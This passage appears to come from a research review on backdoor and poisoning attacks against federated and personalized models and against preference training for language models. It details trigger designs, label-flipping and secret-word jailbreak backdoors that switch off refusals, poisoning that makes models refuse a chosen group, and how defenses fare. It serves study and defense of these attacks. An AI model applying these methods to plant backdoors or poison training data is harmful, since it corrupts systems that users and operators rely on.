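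Differences between clients' data still offered some protection. BapFL's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 68% when the clients' data were similar, but only 18% when most clients had images from only a few classes.

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the attackers also supplied 40% of the updates once the attack began, because the server used five clients per round and both malicious clients took part in every round. The single attacker in Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments supplied about 1%. This difference may explain why Ye and colleagues found that FedBN gave almost no protection. But BapFL still reached 54% on CIFAR-10 with one attacker, who supplied 20% of the updates.

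The table shows how BapFL fared against several defenses on MNIST.

| Defense | Success rate of BapFL | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 98.6% |
| Norm clipping, strictest limit | 46.1% | 95.7% |
| Median | 46.8% | 98.5% |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped from each end | 94.2% | 98.6% |
| Trimmed mean, two values dropped from each end | 52.9% | 98.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.2% | 97.1% |
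| Multi-Krum, attack adapted to it | 70.6% | 97.1% |
| Simple-Tuning | 88.7% | 98.1% |

Dropping one value from each end made no difference, probably because there were two attackers. With five values, dropping two from each end leaves only the median, so the gap between 52.9% and 46.8% suggests that results vary by several points from run to run.

Multi-Krum was the most effective defense, but Ye and colleagues had given it the exact number of attackers. They then adapted the attack by limiting how far the poisoned images could move the shared layers, and the attack's success rate rose from 9% to 71%. Simple-Tuning barely helped, which makes sense if images with the trigger already have the features of the attacker's chosen class.

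PFedBA, an attack by Lyu and colleagues, also works on methods that share the whole model. The attacker adjusts the trigger until learning the backdoor requires nearly the same parameter changes as learning the honest task. Further honest training then does little to remove the backdoor, and the malicious updates look normal to the server.

With 10% of clients malicious and no defense, PFedBA succeeded more than 80% of the time against all ten personalized methods on all four datasets. Against FedRep defended by Multi-Krum on Fashion-MNIST, it succeeded 92% of the time. The model replacement attack succeeded 10% of the time in the same setting, which is about the rate expected by chance from a model without a backdoor.

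Simpler attacks sometimes worked in these experiments too. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, malicious clients that only trained on poisoned data reached an 85% attack success rate against FedRep. Private classifiers may therefore protect mainly against attackers who supply a small share of the updates.

*DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) uses a trigger that covers the whole image. A computer can represent an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the zero-frequency part sets its average brightness. DCInject removes part of this zero-frequency component and adds random noise, shaped so that people are unlikely to notice it. Birhan and colleagues argue that a change to the whole image survives personalization better than a small patch does.

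They tested the attack with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, using FedBN for personalization. The table compares it with BadNet, an older attack whose trigger is a small pixel pattern.

| Dataset | DCInject: success rate | DCInject: clean accuracy | BadNet: success rate | BadNet: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 82.2% | 94.9% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.8% | 52.0% | 92.2% | 52.6% |
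| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.4% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 93.7% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 96.7% | 94.8% | 95.3% |

BadNet did almost as well as DCInject, so these results mainly indicate that FedBN offers little protection when a tenth of clients are malicious. They don't show whether DCInject could work against private classifiers such as FedRep's.

The new trigger had a clearer advantage against I-BAU, a method for removing backdoors from a trained model. On one network, I-BAU lowered DCInject's success rate to 90% and BadNet's to 59%. On another, it lowered them to 66% and 10%.

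### From images to preferences

Nearly all this evidence comes from image classifiers. Lyu and colleagues included one dataset of network traffic from internet-connected devices. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports attacks on models that classify Yelp and IMDB reviews, using rare words as triggers, but those models were not personalized. DCInject relies on an image's average brightness, so it has no direct counterpart for text.

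BapFL's approach could carry over more easily, because the reward-feature model has the same layout as FedRep, with a shared network φ and private weights. In the earlier example, Ana's weights for brevity and thoroughness were (2, 1) and Ben's were (1, 3). Without changing either person's weights, an attacker could train φ to give any answer containing a trigger the features (0.9, 0.8), as if it were both brief and thorough. That answer would score 2.6 for Ana and 3.3 for Ben, higher than either answer about the dripping tap scored for them.

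None of these studies tested such an attack on a reward model. The attack would probably work best with features that almost everyone likes, just as BapFL worked best when clients' data were similar. Someone with unusual tastes might be less exposed.

### A defense designed for personalized models

*BDPFL* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense that runs on the clients. Each client trains two models, one that it exchanges with the server and one that never leaves the device. Both learn from the client's data and, through mutual distillation, from each other's predictions.

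A backdoor could pass from the shared model to the private one in this way, so Zhu and colleagues add two safeguards. They expect backdoors to spread mostly through deeper layers, so they give layer l a weight of 1 / (1 + γl), where γ controls how quickly the weights shrink with depth. They also make the two models produce similar heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the result. A backdoored model's heatmap may highlight the trigger, while training on honest data shifts the highlighted area toward the object in the picture.

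The tests used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and ten taking part in each round. Three malicious clients took part in every round. Zhu and colleagues tried five attacks:

- a version of model replacement that also tries to keep its updates inconspicuous
- Neurotoxin, which puts the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change
- a distributed attack, in which each malicious client plants a different piece of the trigger
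- BapFL
- PFedBA

Without a defense, these attacks succeeded 53% to 100% of the time. BDPFL lowered the success rate to between 1% and 6%, and accuracy on clean images stayed about the same or rose.

Multi-Krum had already lowered the success rates of the three older attacks to between 5% and 9%, though usually with some loss of accuracy. FoolsGold held two of them to between 10% and 17%, but the distributed attack still succeeded 65% to 75% of the time, probably because the attackers planted different pieces, which made their updates less alike. Zhu and colleagues don't compare BDPFL with other defenses on BapFL and PFedBA, where an advantage would matter more.

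Zhu and colleagues also considered attackers who train a backdoored model to produce normal-looking heatmaps. They did not test DCInject, which came later. It might be harder for this defense because its trigger has no single location for a heatmap to highlight. A version for language would need an equivalent of the heatmaps, and each device would still have to train two models.

### How many clients an attacker can control

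In these personalized experiments, malicious clients supplied about 0.5% to 40% of the updates. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that attackers could not control nearly so many clients in a large consumer product. Google's keyboard app Gboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations. Some poisoning studies assume that a quarter of clients are malicious, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones.

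An attacker would have to buy and modify phones, rent a large botnet or compromise a popular app without triggering abuse detection. They would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. A team with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's developer might be able to compromise 10% or more of clients, but could probably take over the server as well.

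Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum share of malicious clients at 0.1% when attackers can only poison the data on a device, and 0.01% when they can send any update. At these levels, random client selection gives the server considerable protection. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, 99.5% of rounds include no malicious client. In the DCInject experiments, about two-thirds of rounds would include at least one.

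In simulations with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, attacks at realistic levels lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point when the server used norm clipping, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean. Norm clipping worked about as well as the more complicated rules and took much less computation. With plain averaging, attackers who fully controlled 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, from 85.4% to 76.4%.

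However, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. A backdoor can work without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs, so their results don't measure how well clipping or random selection would prevent one. In Qin and colleagues' study, a single attacker who sent about 1% of the updates planted backdoors in fully shared models using only poisoned data. That share is still ten times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, and the experiments on personalized models don't cover the range between about 0.1% and 1%.

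BapFL remained effective when malicious clients took part every eighth round, but became much weaker when they took part every sixteenth. If 0.1% of clients were malicious and the server picked 50 per round, a malicious client would appear in only about one round in 20. Scaling up the malicious updates restored BapFL's success rate on MNIST to 84% at the sixteen-round interval, but norm clipping directly limits that tactic.

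Other researchers have tried to make each malicious update more effective. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) presents an attacker who anticipates other users' updates, and Wang and colleagues design backdoors to last after the malicious clients have left. If such methods work at realistic levels, random selection of clients would protect less than the tests of untargeted attacks suggest.

Personalization could also make it easier for an attacker to control a large share of the clients that train a model. Some methods group similar users and train a separate shared model for each group. A hundred malicious clients are 0.00001% of a billion, but 1% of a group of 10,000. An attacker who knew a group's tastes could make the malicious clients imitate them, so that most would be assigned to that group.

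## Malicious participants in federated recommenders and language models

An attacker can target one group of users in a federated recommender, even if the system never sorts users into groups, because devices share only part of what they learn. Each device keeps its own user's vector and trains it on that user's history, while all devices share the item vectors and train them together. A malicious client can't read or alter another person's user vector, but it receives all the item vectors and can propose any change to them.

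FedRecAttack (2022) used publicly available ratings or purchases to estimate other users' vectors, then altered a target item's vector so that the item would score well with those users. FedAttack, also from 2022, was designed to make recommendations worse for everyone. Its malicious clients trained on reversed examples, treating the items that best fit a user's tastes as disliked and the worst-fitting items as liked.

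*Spattack* argues that an attacker may want to promote an item to only some users. For example, a seller of dietary supplements may want older people to see a product but not younger people, who might find the recommendation odd and complain about it.

### How Spattack reaches one group

The attacker starts with a short list of items that the target group tends to choose, such as medications and canes. In the experiments, the group was everyone who had chosen all the items on the list.

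In each round, a malicious client first invents two sets of users. It trains the vectors of one set to fit people who like the listed items, and those of the other to fit people who like random items. It extends the list with items whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the list's average vector. It also pushes the two sets of users apart, because the tastes of real groups overlap.

The client then keeps the invented users fixed and changes the target item's vector until the item scores high for the first set and low for the second. In the made-up example below, each vector has one entry for health products and one for video games, and the recommender multiplies user and item vectors as described earlier. The attacker moves the supplement's vector from (0.4, 0.4) to (1.2, −0.4).

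| | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Invented older user (2, 0.5) | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Invented other user (0.5, 2) | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Real user who likes both (1.5, 1.5) | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The recommender in the experiments used a small neural network instead of simple multiplication, so the malicious clients also changed that network's shared parameters.

Promoting the item to one group can conflict with hiding it from the other. Spattack therefore pulls the target's vector toward the vectors of the listed items, and it adjusts its effort as training proceeds. The malicious client minimizes

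(1 + γ_t · (e/T)²) · L_promote + (1 − γ_n · (e/T)²) · L_demote,

where e is the current round and T is the total number of rounds. The weight γ_t is larger when the item still ranks low for the invented target users, and γ_n is larger when it already ranks low for the others. The squared term keeps both adjustments small in early rounds, when the rankings are unreliable. Without the refinements to either step, the attack reached nobody.

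The table shows the percentage of users who had the target item among their first five or ten recommendations.

| Dataset | Users | Malicious clients | Intended group, top 5 | Others, top 5 | Others, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 943 | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 38.4% |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 0.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Steam (games) | 3,753 | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

On MovieLens-1M, this took about six malicious clients. FedRecAttack reached nobody with the same shares of malicious clients. A-hum, another 2022 attack that invents users, also reached everyone in the intended groups, but it put the item in the top ten for 73% to 100% of other users.

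The percentages make the attack look more precisely targeted than it was. On MovieLens-100K, the intended group had seven people, while about 59 people outside it had the item in their top five and about 359 had it in their top ten. With a shorter list of five items, the group grew to 30 people, and the attack still reached all of them, along with 10% of other users.

An operator monitoring recommendation quality would probably not have noticed the attack. For each user in MovieLens-1M, the researchers held back from training an item the user had chosen. The recommender ranked that item in the top ten for 7.83% of users without the attack and 7.85% with it.

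The median weakened Spattack more clearly than the other robust aggregation rules did, especially on the two MovieLens datasets. But it made recommendations noticeably worse, and it stopped working once 1% of clients were malicious. Bulyan, which applies Multi-Krum and then a trimmed mean, sometimes made the attack stronger.

*Spattack* attributes this to sparse data: few honest clients update any one item, so filtering can remove much of the honest signal. The share of malicious clients therefore understates their influence. Each user trained on the items they had chosen and an equal number of random others, so an average Steam game received updates from only about 45 honest users. Seven malicious clients are 0.2% of all clients but would make up about 13% of those updating that game, and a larger share for an unpopular game.

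### Teaching a shared model to refuse a topic

A few clients can also make a shared language model treat one group badly, even though language models have no item vectors. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tested malicious clients that teach a model to refuse harmless requests about a chosen topic or from a chosen group. The targets were men, the US Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers.

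Ten clients trained adapters for Llama 2 7B over 30 rounds, and the server averaged the adapters. Each honest client had 500 examples of instructions and answers, 3% of which taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. Each malicious client had 500 examples built around refusals on the target topic. The attack's training data also included the same requests about other groups, with normal answers, so that the model would learn to refuse the topic rather than the type of request.

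When one of ten clients was malicious, the shared model refused an average of 59% of requests on the target topics. This rose to 66% when the malicious client also gave the refusal examples extra weight in its loss function. In both cases, the model refused fewer than 10% of requests on other topics, and its helpfulness and safety scores barely changed. The reported share of malicious clients ranges from 1% to 20%. The lowest values presumably come from a different setup, since one client in ten is already 10%.

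With two malicious clients, the model refused 95% of requests about the Democratic Party, or 98% with the altered loss. Al Mamun and colleagues then tried Multi-Krum and three newer defenses: FreqFed, which compares the low-frequency components of updates, and Mesas and AlignIns, which look for statistical outliers and unusual directions. None lowered the refusal rate below 91%.

One explanation is that the model already knows how to refuse. Suppose it gives a certain kind of answer with probability p, and an attacker wants to raise that to α. The smallest possible change in its distribution of answers, measured as KL divergence, is

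α · log(α / p) + (1 − α) · log((1 − α) / (1 − p)).

If the model refuses a harmless request 1% of the time, raising that to 90% takes a change of about 3.8. If it gives some unfamiliar answer only 0.001% of the time, raising that to 90% takes a change of about 10.0. Teaching it a new range of answers requires a further change, because the attacker must also control which of those answers the model gives.

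Measurements of the adapters fit this account. Updates that taught refusals were closer to the previous shared model than honest updates were, so a defense that rejects unusually large changes would not have caught them.

These clients trained on example answers rather than comparisons between answers. An attacker could pursue the same goal with preference data by marking a refusal as the chosen answer and a helpful reply as the rejected one, but Al Mamun and colleagues did not test this.

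### Harmful training data from three clients in ten

According to Al Mamun and colleagues, existing defenses stop malicious clients that use trigger phrases to make a model give harmful answers. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe-FedLLM* that those defenses did much less against clients that trained on harmful answers without using a trigger.

The simulation had ten clients with 500 examples each. Honest clients used ordinary chatbot conversations, and malicious clients used collections of harmful requests and answers. The server picked three clients at random in each of 100 rounds.

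Three metrics measured the finished model's answers to harmful requests. The first is a pattern check that searches the answers for fixed wording. The second, MD-Judge, is a language model that evaluates each answer together with its request, so it can also detect harm without telltale wording. The third is the average score from a reward model trained on human preferences. A separate benchmark measured helpfulness on ordinary questions.

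The table gives the percentage of answers that the pattern check and MD-Judge rated safe. In every row except the first, three of the ten clients were malicious. The honest clients used conversations from the LMSYS-Chat dataset.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: pattern check | Llama 3.1 8B: MD-Judge | Qwen2.5 7B: pattern check | Qwen2.5 7B: MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no malicious clients | 90.8% | 75.8% | 97.7% | 96.2% |
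| Plain averaging | 51.7% | 14.8% | 60.8% | 44.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2% | 20.6% | 72.9% | 59.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5% | 11.4% | 60.4% | 43.5% |
| FoolsGold | 53.3% | 18.1% | 72.1% | 61.0% |
| Safe-FedLLM, checking each training step | 88.9% | 76.4% | 70.4% | 58.5% |
| Safe-FedLLM, checking the final update | 84.4% | 66.0% | 69.0% | 56.7% |
| Safe-FedLLM, checking a second adapter | 91.9% | 77.1% | 97.9% | 96.9% |

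On Llama, Multi-Krum recovered only a small part of the lost safety, and the trimmed mean recovered none. When the honest clients used the WildChat dataset instead, all three older rules left the MD-Judge score slightly lower than plain averaging did. Multi-Krum and FoolsGold worked better on Qwen than on Llama, each raising that score by about 15 points or more in the setting above.

The small number of clients per round probably made the older rules look worse. With three malicious clients among ten and three clients picked at random each round, malicious clients form a majority in about 18% of rounds. In those rounds, a rule that follows the majority favors the attackers.

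The Llama model's helpfulness score rose from 2.7 without malicious clients to 3.2 with them, so an operator who tracked only helpfulness would have missed the damage.

Safe-FedLLM uses a *probe*, a small classifier that estimates whether an update is malicious. Tao and colleagues train the probe on labeled examples of honest and malicious updates before federated training starts. The probe is a logistic regression on the changes to one of the adapter's two matrices in the model's first layer, scaled to a standard length so that only their direction matters. The server then gives suspicious clients less weight in the average and skips a round if nearly all clients look suspicious.

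The three versions apply the probe to different updates. The first checks every step of a client's local training and keeps earlier results, and the second checks only the final update. The probe becomes less accurate in both versions as the shared model changes, so both versions fix each client's weight after 20 rounds. In the third version, each client also trains a second adapter that the server uses only for checking. If the probe flags a share ρ of the steps, the client's weight becomes (1 − ρ)⁷, so a client with three flagged steps out of ten keeps about 8% of its weight.

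On Llama, the third version flagged at least 99% of malicious updates and fewer than 1% of honest ones. However, the probe was trained on updates produced from different examples in the same harmful datasets that the malicious clients used. Tao and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker. Because each client trains the second adapter itself, a malicious client might be able to train it on clean data and send a poisoned update from the main adapter.

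The defense also needs a new probe for each base model, and all clients must start from the same random adapter values. Preference training is harder to defend this way because, while people can label a bomb recipe as harmful, it is less clear what training examples would teach a probe to tell fake preferences from real ones.

### Federated systems that learn personal preferences

Some newer systems apply federated learning to preference training. In *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), each client collects feedback and runs reinforcement learning on its own device. The client's reward is R = R₀ + λH, where R₀ comes from the task, H is the user's feedback and λ sets how much that feedback counts. The server then combines the clients' models by federated averaging. In a test with ten MovieLens users and simulated feedback, accuracy at predicting high ratings rose from 63% to 78% over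 five rounds.

The proof that FedRLHF converges assumes a limit on the size of the human feedback term, H. This limits the effect of a false rating, but it doesn't restrict the model updates a malicious client can send. Fan and colleagues mention that the server could combine client updates using a median instead of an average, and they leave better robustness to future work.

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies malicious participants in federated reinforcement learning and proposes dividing participants into groups. Its theoretical results indicate that a model will behave much as it did before the attack if the number of malicious participants is less than half the number of groups.

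*FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the model private. Clients share an adapter for a frozen language model, but each keeps its own output layer, a small reward model and a module that blends shared and local features. Training uses the DPO loss, but adds the difference between the private reward model's scores for the two answers to DPO's usual comparison of them. In a test with three clients whose data covered question answering, programming and general instructions, FedPDPO correctly predicted 73.4% of choices on average, compared with 70.6% for the best alternative.

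This layout resembles that of FedPer and FedRep, whose private classifiers stopped some backdoors but not BapFL. FedPDPO's training schedule might suit an attack like BapFL. In each round, an honest client first trains its private components with the adapter frozen, then trains the adapter with the private components frozen. A malicious client could follow the same order, using honest comparisons in the first step and poisoned ones in the second. The tests of FedPDPO used only 3 to 11 clients, so one attacker would supply roughly 9% to 33% of the updates.

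As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of deliberate attacks on FedRLHF, FedPDPO or any other federated system for personalized preference training. The closest experiment used a shared model and clients with no malicious intent. In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with federated DPO on ten clients' data. About 40% of the examples were harmful, some of which the researchers made by flipping preference labels. Afterward, a program that repeatedly rewords harmful requests got the model to comply 77% of the time.

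The proposed defense uses a small classifier on each device to find harmful prompts. For these prompts, it makes a refusal the chosen answer and the harmful reply the rejected one. This can help clients who don't know that their data are harmful, but a malicious client could switch the classifier off.

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, argue that preference training should become distributed, partly because robust aggregation can limit what any one client does. But they acknowledge that an attacker's update may look just like one from an honest client with unusual tastes, and that telling the two apart is an open problem.

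Grouping clients with similar tastes would make honest updates within each group more alike. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) describes FedBiscuit, which groups clients this way and trains a reward model for each group. The reward models then vote on which answers a single language model should learn to prefer.

Voting by group could help malicious clients that join a group by imitating its tastes. Suppose 100 clients are split equally into five groups, a majority of each group's clients controls its reward model, and a majority of reward models decides each vote. An attacker would need 51 clients for a majority in a single pool, but only 33 to control three reward models, with 11 in each of three groups.

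## Hidden triggers planted by dishonest annotators

A company that trains one shared language model in its own data center may pay outside annotators to write prompts and choose between answers. Although these annotators can't submit model updates, a dishonest one can use this work to plant a backdoor. An early demonstration, BadGPT, used a rare word to make a reward model favor positive sentiment. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to plant a trigger that would make a model comply with any harmful request.

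### A secret word that switches off refusals

The attacker writes requests for harmful content and ends each one with a secret word. When the system shows two answers, the attacker marks the more harmful one as preferred. Other annotators prefer harmless answers, so the model should learn to refuse harmful requests unless they contain the word. Rando and Tramèr simulated this on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using about 42,500 public comparisons from Anthropic. They added the word to some prompts and flipped the labels on those prompts.

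The table shows how often the smaller reward model gave the harmless answer the higher score.

| Poisoned comparisons | Prompts without the trigger | Prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (about 210) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 210 false comparisons were enough to make the reward model favor the harmful answer more than half the time when the trigger was present. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The larger reward model was about as vulnerable.

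The language model was harder to corrupt, and began to comply with triggered requests only when 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100) were poisoned. One reason is that the attacker doesn't write or label answers during reinforcement learning, so a harmful answer can get a high score only if the language model happens to write one.

The size of the reward model's error matters as well. In the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If a model initially gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, a gap of β in favor of that answer raises this to only 2.7%, and reaching 50% takes a gap of 4.6β. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model became more confident in its wrong rankings as the share of poisoned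 data grew. This may be why poisoning 0.5% of the data reversed many rankings, but changing the language model's behavior took 5%.

A larger share also put more triggered prompts into the reinforcement-learning stage, because the experiment reused the reward model's prompts there. With fresh prompts, the language model would not encounter the trigger during that stage, and the attack might fail. A 3% share was enough with two passes of reinforcement learning instead of one, though the backdoor was weaker. An attack limited to requests about murder also worked at 3%, but had little effect on other harmful topics.

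Reinforcement learning did help the attacker in one way. The full process produced a backdoor that worked on new prompts and topics, while supervised training on the same poisoned data did not.

Operators can't stop this attack by deleting harmful prompts, since the model needs them to learn to refuse. Asking a second person to label a sample of the comparisons should work better, because an honest annotator would usually contradict the false labels. But honest annotators also disagree with one another, so a few contradictions are weak evidence of an attack. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, which would stop a lone attacker from pairing the trigger with a false label.

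Reinforcement learning that scores answers with fixed rules has no outside preference labels to corrupt, as *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out. However, no fixed rule can determine whether a particular user likes short answers.

### Flipped labels and an ordinary trigger

An unusual trigger word added to thousands of prompts is easy to find. RankPoison, the attack in *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), avoids adding one by changing only labels. Its trigger is a common question word that already appears in many of the prompts. The attack aims to make answers longer, which costs customers more when a provider charges by length.

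RankPoison starts with pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer. It keeps the pairs whose two answers get the closest scores from a clean reward model, then flips the labels on those with the largest difference in length. This method is simpler than later attacks that choose labels by optimization.

Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in a dataset about harmlessness and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The model gave longer answers than a clean model to 70.15% of questions with the trigger and 54.37% of those without it. Chance alone would give around 50%, so the effect spread little to questions without the trigger.

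Without a trigger, RankPoison lengthened 73% of answers, while flipping random pairs in which the shorter answer had won lengthened 57%. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with RankPoison and to 13.7% with random flips. Carefully choosing which pairs to flip therefore made the attack stronger and harder to notice.

Relabeling would probably catch fewer of these flips, because the two answers are often about equally safe, and honest people could prefer either. An auditor could instead check whether longer answers win unusually often for certain kinds of questions.

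### Comparing 22 models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to find out how much the choice of model matters. They poisoned only the preference data, trained the models with DPO, and used a short everyday sentence at the end of the prompt as the trigger.

The first task was to make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of the comparisons (about 4,800) to include the target name or topic. Success was the increase in the percentage of triggered answers that mentioned it, compared with a clean model.

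The second task was to degrade one quality of the answers: helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or instruction-following. The attack flipped 5% of the labels (3,098) on pairs whose answers had similar overall quality but differed in the target quality. A separate reward model then measured the drop in quality in points.

The table gives the average over the four targets of each task.

| Model series | Parameters (billions) | Increase in mentions (percentage points) | Loss of quality (points) |
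|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 / 7 / 14 / 32 | 8.0 / 31.0 / 78.3 / 54.0 | 16.3 / 27.6 / 30.9 / 33.5 |
| Qwen1.5 | 4 / 14 | 36.8 / 81.9 | 24.5 / 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1 / 7 | 9.7 / 15.0 | 13.1 / 17.3 |
| Llama 2 | 7 / 13 | 66.9 / 12.0 | 20.2 / 24.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 / 9 | 10.6 / 8.9 | 20.1 / 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 / 9 | 2.3 / 0.7 | 24.1 / 26.9 |

Larger models did not reliably resist the first attack, and in every series they lost more quality in the second. But they also started with higher quality. The smallest Qwen2.5 model lost 36 of its 46 helpfulness points (78%), and the 14-billion-parameter version lost a similar share, 53 of 65 (82%). These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results may not hold for much larger ones.

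The attack's effect depended as much on the target as on the model. On Llama 3 8B, the attack raised mentions of Trump by 86 percentage points but mentions of Tesla by only 6. Across all models, helpfulness and instruction-following fell much further than truthfulness and honesty.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison share from 0.01% to 5% and found a log-linear relation. For Tesla on Llama 3 8B, it was

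log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poison share. With natural logarithms, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the number of mentions by about 4.2.

| Poison share | Predicted share of answers that mention Tesla |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

For this target, the formula from Fu and colleagues implies that the attack would have almost no effect at 0.1% poison and would become powerful only at several percent. This conflicts with their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behavior. The formula also cannot hold at every poisoning level, since it predicts that more than 100% of Qwen1.5 14B's answers will mention Tesla at a 5% share.

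The attack's effect depended heavily on the trigger's wording. The everyday sentence raised Llama 3 8B's mentions of Tesla by 6 percentage points, while an out-of-place phrase raised them by 94. Single everyday words raised them by 7 to 57 points. Honest annotators' prompts may also contain everyday words, which would weaken the trigger's association with the attacker's target.

Some triggers that were not in the training data also activated the backdoors. Paraphrases of the everyday sentence lowered Llama 3 8B's helpfulness by 2 to 19 points, compared with 48 for the original. In another test, each prompt stated the current year, and only comparisons dated 2024 or 2025 were poisoned. Helpfulness was about 63 for 2020 to 2023 and 27 for 2024 and 2025. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although the training data did not include those years.

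The two tasks require different audits. In the first, the rewritten answers that mentioned Tesla averaged 59.5 points for quality, compared with 60.6 for the originals and 55.3 for the rejected answers. A second annotator would therefore usually agree that the poisoned answer was better than the rejected one. Counting names would detect the attack much better, because only 56 of the 160,800 preferred answers in the original training data mentioned Tesla, and the attack added thousands.

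For the second task, keeping only the 10% of comparisons that scored best for instruction-following cut Llama 3 8B's loss of helpfulness from 48 points to 8. A safety filter on the model's answers made almost no difference, since an unhelpful answer isn't necessarily unsafe.

### When the labels are honest or the dataset is clean

*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes BadReward, an attack on image generators in which honest annotators supply all the labels. It relies on a common design for image reward models, in which a public encoder turns a picture into a list of features and the model learns only how to score them.

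Suppose the attacker wants the model to produce people with glasses when users ask for pictures of old people. The attacker takes a good picture of an old man without glasses and slightly changes its pixels until the encoder gives it nearly the same features as a picture of an old man with glasses. To a person, the picture still looks much the same. The attacker submits it for annotation alongside a worse picture. Annotators prefer the altered picture because it is better, and the reward model learns to favor glasses.

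Duan and colleagues poisoned 3% of the training pairs and tested the attack on the image generator SD Turbo. Without the attack, 11% of its pictures of old people had glasses. When the attacker controlled the labels and used pictures with visible glasses, the share rose to 92–100%. With the disguised pictures, it was 73–83%. The attacker had to know which encoder the reward model used.

Relabeling these pairs would only confirm the honest labels. Duan and colleagues suggest comparing the reward model's scores with those of other models, but they did not test this. It might work because the attacker designed the pictures for one encoder. A personalized reward model built on a public encoder could have the same weakness. For text, the attacker would need to find natural wording with misleading features, because words can't change as imperceptibly as pixels.

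An audit can also fail because someone changes the data afterward. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, consider a customer who gives a clean dataset to a dishonest training platform. The platform uses a classifier to find comparisons on a chosen topic and flips their labels before training the reward model.

In the experiment, the customer wanted a language model to produce less hate speech. The dataset had 6,192 comparisons, a quarter of which involved hate speech. Flipping all the hate-speech comparisons lowered a DistilBERT reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and a GPT-2 reward model's from 66.7% to 63.4%. Language models trained with the corrupted reward models generally wrote answers that a clean reward model scored lower. Even flipping only a quarter of the hate-speech comparisons, about 6% of the dataset, noticeably changed the scores.

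All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and no people judged the answers. Still, a customer could easily mistake a three-point drop in accuracy for ordinary variation. The customer would do better to test the finished reward model on each important topic, using comparisons the platform never received, because rechecking the original dataset wouldn't help.

### Natural triggers in a personalized model

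An attacker who plans to type the trigger can use a secret word. To affect other people, the attacker needs a trigger that those people will include in their own prompts, such as a topic, a tone or a dialect.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a topic as the trigger, using a training process adapted from Fu and colleagues. When 10% of the comparisons were poisoned, models became more likely to express negative opinions about AI when the topic came up, even if the user hadn't asked for an opinion. But the models' learned preference for the poisoned answers carried over only partly to the answers they wrote.

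*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an angry tone combined with a violent request as the trigger. Dutta and colleagues generated more than 5,000 angry sentences, grouped similar ones, and put a representative of each group into the poisoned comparisons. The resulting backdoor responded to unfamiliar angry sentences better than backdoors with fixed triggers did. They say that attackers could target demographic attributes in the same way, but this remains a proposed extension.

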